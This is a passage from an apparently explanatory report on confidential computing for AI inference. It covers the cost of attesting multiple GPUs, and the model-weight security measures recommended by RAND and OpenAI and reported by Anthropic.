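If the second GPU also has a confidential mode, the VM could attest each GPU separately, agree a key with each, and decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. A prompt of 2,000 tokens would produce about 33 MB of this traffic. At the 9.6 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted copies on a newer NVIDIA GPU, the copy into the VM and the copy out of it would each take 3.4 milliseconds. Most services could tolerate that, although the small copies for each new token would add more delay.

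The tenant would then need two sets of certificates, two lists of expected hashes and two revocation services, one from each maker. Each GPU could get evidence about the other only through the VM. The whole arrangement would therefore depend on the CPU, and someone who extracted the CPU's signing key, as the TEE.fail team did, could put a fake machine between the GPUs. Forough and colleagues list a related problem, compound attestation across chains of agents, as unsolved.

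### What AI developers and RAND have asked for

Companies that train large models have their own reasons to want such a layer, since the weights may be their most valuable property. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and use confidential computing to protect the weights while they are in use.

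RAND thought that stopping the most capable states would take more than this. It recommended physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It also called for new hardware that would store the weights and allow only inference, much as banks keep cryptographic keys in modules that use a key without revealing it. Such a device would meet many of the requirements above by putting the processors, memory and links inside one boundary.

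OpenAI asked for something similar in May 2024, in *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. It wanted accelerators that could prove their identity cryptographically, weights that stayed encrypted until they reached an authorised GPU, and stronger isolation of networks and tenants.

Developers have mostly reported deploying more conventional protections. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its models in May 2025, it reported more than 100 controls, including approval by two people for access to weights and a limit on outgoing network traffic. The traffic limit takes advantage of the weights' large size. At one megabit per second, copying the 140 GB model above would take 13 days, long enough for someone to notice. The limit would protect prompts and keys much less because they are small.

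Confidential computing itself is spreading more slowly. Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most inference still runs without it because of its overhead, which they put at 10 to 20 per cent. In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, cited by Forough and colleagues, 18 per cent of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57 per cent were testing it. The survey covered 15 industries and many kinds of work, so it is weak evidence of how the largest AI developers protect their weights.
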